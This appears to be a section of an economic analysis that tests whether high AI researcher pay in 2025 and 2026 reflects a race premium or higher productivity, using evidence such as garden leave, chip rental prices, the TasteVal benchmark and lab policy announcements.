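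It is hard to detect a race premium by comparing the pay of researchers hired from a rival with that of other hires. A professor whom both labs want is as valuable to keep from the rival as one of the rival's own staff, because the value depends on where the researcher would otherwise go. A rival's employee also has an employer who may match the offer, which would raise pay in any market. And the hiring lab learns the results of the rival's experiments, which would be worth paying for even if there were no reward for being first. People from a company that recently gave up training large models would make a useful comparison, because they know valuable results too but hiring them doesn't hurt anyone still in the race.

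At the end of 2025 a large Chinese technology company offered core engineers at leading model startups triple their pay, according to ChinaTechNews. Startups had to raise pay to about 10 million yuan a year to keep their staff. An offer aimed at competitors' best people fits a race premium, but the company may also have been short of experienced people. Tech Planet, the Chinese outlet that first reported the offers, describes them as a way for the company to strengthen its model team quickly. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what the company offered equally good people who didn't work for competitors.

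Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki Data figures reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The figures don't measure pay, but they suggest that when a top lab loses a researcher, a competitor usually gains one.

#### Paying people not to work

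Google DeepMind has also paid people for doing no work. Some of its staff in Britain couldn't join a competitor for six months after they quit, or in fewer cases for up to a year, and received their salary during this "garden leave", according to Al-Sibai, in *Google Is Allegedly Paying Top AI Researchers to Just Sit Around*. The account comes from former employees cited by Business Insider, according to HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025).

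Garden leave can't be a reward for productivity, because the researcher does no research during it. Suppose Google pays someone on $1 million a year to stay home for six months. In the earlier level two-lab race, with a $1 trillion prize and κ at 0.075, the leave would be worth its $500,000 cost if it kept the rival from gaining about 70 seconds. The payments therefore show that Google wants to keep people from joining its rivals, but the denial value could be very small.

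Secrecy may explain most of it. A researcher's knowledge of Google's methods goes out of date during the leave. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, the clauses especially affected people on key projects such as Google's Gemini models. These people know the most useful secrets, but they are also the people a rival would most like to employ. The length of the leave also fits the secrecy explanation. Nolan writes that in 2025 DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some commercially sensitive papers, so Google may have thought its results stayed valuable for about half a year.

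Secrets lose their value with time, but a good researcher is about as useful to a rival after a year as on the first day. A lab that mainly feared for its secrets would therefore pay for leave only until they were out of date. If it mainly feared losing the researcher's skill, it would want the longest leave the law allows for all its best people, including those who know nothing about its main models.

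Garden leave might even save Google money. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked, according to TechRepublic. If the clauses deter other bidders, Google can pay less to the people who stay. For example, paying 100 researchers $200,000 less each per year would save $20 million a year, enough to cover six months of leave for 40 people on $1 million salaries. An employer that didn't care about being first would want those savings too.

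### When labs draw level or apart

If the race premium is large, pay should be highest when the top labs are level and lower once one is clearly ahead, because gaining a month is worth most when the race is close. Higher productivity doesn't imply this pattern, since a tool that makes researchers more productive is useful to a lab whether it is ahead or behind.

Google seemed to leave the race in 2026 and then came back. Its Gemini 3 Pro was arguably the best model in the world in November 2025, according to *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an analysis by Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. But when they published it on 7 August, they no longer considered DeepMind a frontier lab and put its chance of catching up at basically zero. Google had just replaced DeepMind's leadership, and several of the lab's most senior engineers were leaving to found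 a startup. Less than eight weeks later, Google's new model scored 53 points on an index of many benchmarks, which matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was 23 points more than Google's previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

If Google had believed in August that it was permanently behind, any race premium in its offers should have shrunk and then recovered in the autumn. But Google's executives presumably knew how the new model was coming along. The episode shows that outsiders can badly misjudge the gap between labs, and a race premium depends on how large the labs themselves believe the gap is.

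It's also unclear whether a lab's withdrawal should have made the other labs pay more or less. In the earlier three-lab example, each lab would pay up to $250 million for the researcher who saves seven hours when all three are level. If one lab drops out and the other two stay level, the figure rises to $375 million because each has only one rival left. So a withdrawal should lower what the remaining labs pay only if it leaves one lab far ahead of the others.

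The size of the effect also depends on κ. In the two-lab race, a six-month gap halves the value of a month if κ is 0.30 but lowers it by only 5% if κ is 0.075. Pay figures are much too rough to show a 5% change, so steady pay would be evidence against a very decisive race but not against a moderately decisive one.

A lab that falls behind may also have to pay more to keep people who want to work for a winner. In July some DeepMind staff blamed their burnout on feeling a step behind competitors, while others tied low morale to Google's military work, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Meta was lagging when it made its enormous offers in 2025. That contradicts the simplest version of the hump, although a lab that hopes to close the whole gap at once has good reason to bid high.

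The Zeki figures don't closely follow Google's position in the race. About 12 researchers and advanced engineers joined DeepMind for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, compared with about two in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan reports that staff blamed the recent departures partly on cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft and partly on the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public. If DeepMind had dropped out of the race, other labs would have had little reason to hire its people just to weaken it. Meta and Microsoft probably wanted the researchers' and engineers' work, although they may also have doubted that DeepMind was out of the race.

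### The same skills outside the race

Someone who can train a large model can also work for a university, a trading firm or a carmaker. These employers gain nothing from a frontier lead, so a race gives them no reason of their own to value researchers more. Better AI tools would give them a reason if the tools also made their researchers more productive.

A race may also raise researchers' pay outside the AI labs, because other employers have to keep their staff from leaving for the labs, so it helps to look at the number of jobs too. Suppose a trading firm gains $3 million a year from a researcher who could earn $2 million at a lab. If a race raises the lab's offer to $5 million, the firm can't match it without losing money. If better tools instead make researchers everywhere two and a half times as productive, the researcher is worth $7.5 million to the firm, which can match a $5 million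 offer and might hire several more researchers. When pay rises but jobs outside the labs decline, this suggests that labs are outbidding other employers, though they might be doing so because of larger compute budgets. Growth in both pay and jobs outside the labs suggests that researchers have become more useful there.

Trading firms are a poor comparison in one respect, because they may already be paying the defense premium that Glode and Lowery describe. University pay is also a flawed comparison because it depends on salary scales and research grants, so it could stay flat for years even if researchers there were becoming much more productive.

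Companies that use AI in ordinary products are probably the best comparison. According to ChinaTechNews, Chinese carmakers, drug companies and manufacturers now compete for AI specialists, and they want to cut costs on factory lines rather than raise benchmark scores. In October 2026 Wu Tian, a vice-president of the search company Baidu, left after nearly 20 years to run the AI institute of Sany, a heavy machinery maker. These companies' demand for researchers has almost nothing to do with a race at the frontier, but the article doesn't include their pay figures.

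It does describe pay at startups that build AI applications. They used to offer less cash than large technology companies and compensate with stock options, but now they often match or exceed the cash and still offer options. So the best people in China could probably earn a lot even if nobody were racing to build the most capable model. But these startups may be in winner-take-all contests of their own. The large companies also pay in shares, so a startup that matches their cash may not match their total pay.

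Comparing companies at different distances from the frontier is less informative. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese lab DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American labs still pay about twice as much. Differences in compute could explain all of that gap, without any premium for being closer to winning. If pay follows the rule that Gabaix and Landier found for chief executives, an employer with ten times the compute pays about 2.15 times as much. DeepSeek's pay may also include a race premium, since it is trying to catch up with the leaders.

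### Other ways to buy time

A lab that values a one-month lead at billions of dollars should pay extra for anything else that saves a month, such as chips that arrive in January instead of July or a data centre that already has power. If labs pay researchers a large premium but won't pay more for early chips, the premium is probably for something that chips can't provide, such as secrets or exceptional judgement.

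Chip prices are weak evidence of a race, because a chip is also worth more if better researchers or better AI models can do more with it. The extra that labs pay to get the same chips sooner would be better evidence. Having a chip six months early is worth what it earns in those six months, plus, if there is a race, the value of improving the lab's odds of winning.

One recent deal looks like a payment for speed. According to a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, Google pays the rocket company SpaceX, which also has an AI division, $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's AI chips. That is about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the spot price (the price of renting chips without a long contract), which had already risen by 40% since February. On these figures, Google pays about $450 million a month more than it would at the spot price, or $5.4 billion a year. In the level two-lab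 race with κ at 0.075, it would recover this sum if the chips gained it about nine days a year.

The Dwarkesh Podcast post explains the high price without such a race. Labs can't rely on spot rentals, because they need many chips in one place and have to protect their models and their customers' data. Compute also becomes more valuable as AI improves. If a chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price. Supply can't easily keep up, because the labs' compute only triples each year, and more than half of that growth comes from taking manufacturing capacity from phones and other devices. Google may also want the chips for its cloud customers.

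SpaceX is helping its competitors by renting them chips. A company that expected a decisive race would charge extra for that help, just as the sellers and buyers in Jehiel and colleagues' model consider who ends up with an object. Part of the high price might be this extra charge, but it would look the same as payment for security and scale.

Google's own chip sales are harder to reconcile with a high denial value. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of the AI chips Google ships from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, which already rents hundreds of thousands more. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, has said such sales follow naturally from being a "platform company". Kan and colleagues expect an operating margin in the low 30s per cent on sales of complete systems. That is a good margin, but it seems low if Google thinks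 the sales give a direct rival the means to win a trillion-dollar race.

Google has thus paid researchers to stay away from its rivals while selling one of those rivals enormous numbers of chips. It may have changed its mind between 2025 and 2026, or its cloud business may have more influence than its research lab. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so it gains something if Anthropic wins. But a simpler explanation is that a researcher who leaves can tell a rival how Google trains Gemini, and selling chips doesn't reveal that. This makes secrecy a more convincing reason for the garden leave.

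### Measuring productivity directly

If researchers earn more because they have become more productive, each should be adding more progress with the same compute than before, and the increase should have started at about the time their pay rose. A race premium could raise their pay without any change in their productivity.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the lab, although AI is automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the lab's internal measure of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

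Meanwhile, DeepMind's research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year since 2022, according to the Zeki figures. If progress continued at the same rate, progress per person would fall by about a fifth each year. That is an average, and the marginal researcher could have done better or worse, but it gives little sign of rising productivity.

In an interview published on 29 November, however, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks to 18 November. The share of code changes made mostly with AI had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September, though about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions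 from people.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. AI could contribute a lot to research that would otherwise have slowed down, keeping the overall pace the same. A lab can also release models more often without making faster progress. The report covers an earlier period than the interview, and the pace may have changed since. But an executive describing the company's success has less reason to be careful than someone writing a safety report, so the report probably deserves more weight for the period it covers.

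Evidence from outside the labs is similar. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds no appreciable acceleration so far in the public record of algorithmic optimisation (finding more efficient ways to compute something). METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little compute. The public record omits whatever the labs keep secret, and several labs have announced that their AI tools found ways to make the labs' own systems more efficient.

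#### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill that supposedly makes star researchers so valuable. The model being tested proposes experiments for eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results, so a model can't score well just by being a good programmer. Each attempt can use one H100 GPU for 40 hours.

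Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and gave them the same budget and the same AI programmer. They then compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. If the expert used 40 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needs 20 to match it, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

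A lab can't expect its research to speed up by a factor of 2.3 on this evidence. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The problems also come with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. And none of the 540 solutions they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. (The human experts' solutions didn't either.)

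AI that chose experiments well came too late to explain Meta's offers in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so an expert could match its final result with 7% of the compute, and progress remained slow until December 2025. Coding tools were better by that summer, but Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that they slowed engineers down. The offers could still reflect larger compute budgets or the superstar effect, neither of which requires better research methods or a race.

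Higher productivity is a more plausible explanation for pay in 2026, but TasteVal can't show how much of the rise comes from productivity, because it measures what AI can do without a human expert. If AI chooses experiments well, a lab might pay more for the few people who can direct hundreds of AI systems and less for everyone else.

Results like these can also raise a race premium by persuading executives that a takeoff is near. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. But if a lab believed the 2028 date, it would value a lead more and might raise its offers before its researchers had achieved anything extra. Pay and measured AI ability would then rise together even if the race caused the whole increase in pay.

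### Events that change the race

An event that makes a lead less valuable without affecting how research works should lower any race premium and leave the rest of pay unchanged. The best events for this test would be surprises that affect only some labs. The events of 2025 and 2026 fall well short of this, but it is still possible to work out how each should affect pay.

#### Fewer Chinese labs

The number of Chinese companies that train large models from scratch has fallen to about a dozen. With fewer employers competing for them, people with this experience should earn less, unless each remaining company has become more afraid of losing them to a competitor. Glode and Lowery's formula suggests that this fear adds very little to pay when there are so many competitors. If 20 equally matched companies became 12, pay would rise only from about 1.05 to 1.09 times the value of a researcher's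 own work. Higher productivity at the remaining companies could also raise pay, but those companies should then want to hire more people.

The headhunter told Tech Planet that hiring for general-purpose models fell markedly in 2026, but pay at the top rose. He recalled placing someone at a leading model startup for 4 million yuan a year, which was high at the time. Key staff at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot, now often earn 10 million yuan within three to five years of graduating. The turning point was the offer of triple pay at the end of 2025.

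A general increase in productivity doesn't explain the rise in pay well, because it wouldn't normally come with less hiring. It also doesn't explain why pay jumped after one company's offer. A race between the two or three strongest companies would fit better, since a defense premium is much larger with so few competitors. But the headhunter said that companies used to make offers to candidates who would score 60 or 70 out of 100 and now want people who would score 80 or 90, so part of the rise in pay may reflect better hires. Application startups and manufacturers were also bidding for the same people, so the number of employers who wanted them may not have fallen.

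#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic had been level with a single rival and the delay put it six weeks behind, the value of a month to either lab would fall by less than 1% with κ at 0.075, by about 4% with κ at 0.30 and by about 36% with κ at 1. So the delay would give the labs a reason to change their offers noticeably only if the race were extremely decisive.

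The loss of time may be much smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The announcement isn't a clean test of a race premium against productivity, because Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which changes its position in the race and makes its researchers slightly less productive.

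#### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

A binding limit would make a small lead much less valuable. If the leading lab is three months ahead and has to wait four months at a limit, its rival catches up before the wait ends. Yearly pay for people who make models more capable should then fall, even if they are as good at research as before. Pay for safety researchers might rise, because their work would get a lab past the limit. Comparing the two groups would help tell a race premium from higher productivity, since AI tools that make both more productive should raise pay for both.

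But a limit also delays the ordinary revenue from better models, so pay for capability research might fall even if it included no race premium. A slower takeoff would also keep people useful for longer, and in Gan's model a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 69. In the earlier contract example, a lab that expected both a race and automation after two years would pay two and a half times as much per year as a lab that expected neither, but only a quarter more in total for a four-year contract. The premium would be much easier to see in yearly pay than in the value of long contracts.

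Labs will pay less only if they expect the limits to bind their rivals too. Gan finds that when one lab slows down alone, the others slow down by less than it does. Both November announcements also came too late to affect most of the year's pay.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster as it did before. A race premium should therefore stay the same.

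The accord does not limit how fast labs develop AI, so it is a useful check on the method. If capability researchers' pay dropped right after it, something other than a speed limit must have caused the drop, and a similar drop after a real speed limit would be weaker evidence of a race premium. Audits may increase demand for safety staff, so their pay is less useful for this check. Anthropic's stock market listing in November complicates comparisons of pay before and after the accord, because its employees are paid partly in shares.

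The table sets out the predictions and the evidence for all six tests:

| Test | If there is a race premium | If productivity has risen | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of hires | Labs pay extra for rivals' staff and may pay people to stay idle | Origin makes no difference, and idle time earns nothing | Google paid for garden leave, perhaps to protect secrets |
| Closeness | Pay is highest when labs are level | Pay doesn't depend on the gap | Google fell behind and caught up, but the figures cover moves, not pay |
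| Same skills elsewhere | Outside employers pay more and hire fewer people | They pay more and hire more people | Chinese startups match large companies' cash, and manufacturers are hiring |
| Other ways to buy time | Labs pay extra to get chips early | Chips are worth more whenever they arrive | Google rents chips at twice the spot price but sells its own to Anthropic |
| Direct measures | Progress per researcher needn't change | It rises when pay does | No clear speed-up at Google; AI became much better at choosing experiments only after the 2025 offers |
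| Events | Pay follows the value of a lead | Pay doesn't react | Top Chinese pay rose as labs withdrew; the November proposals are too recent to judge |
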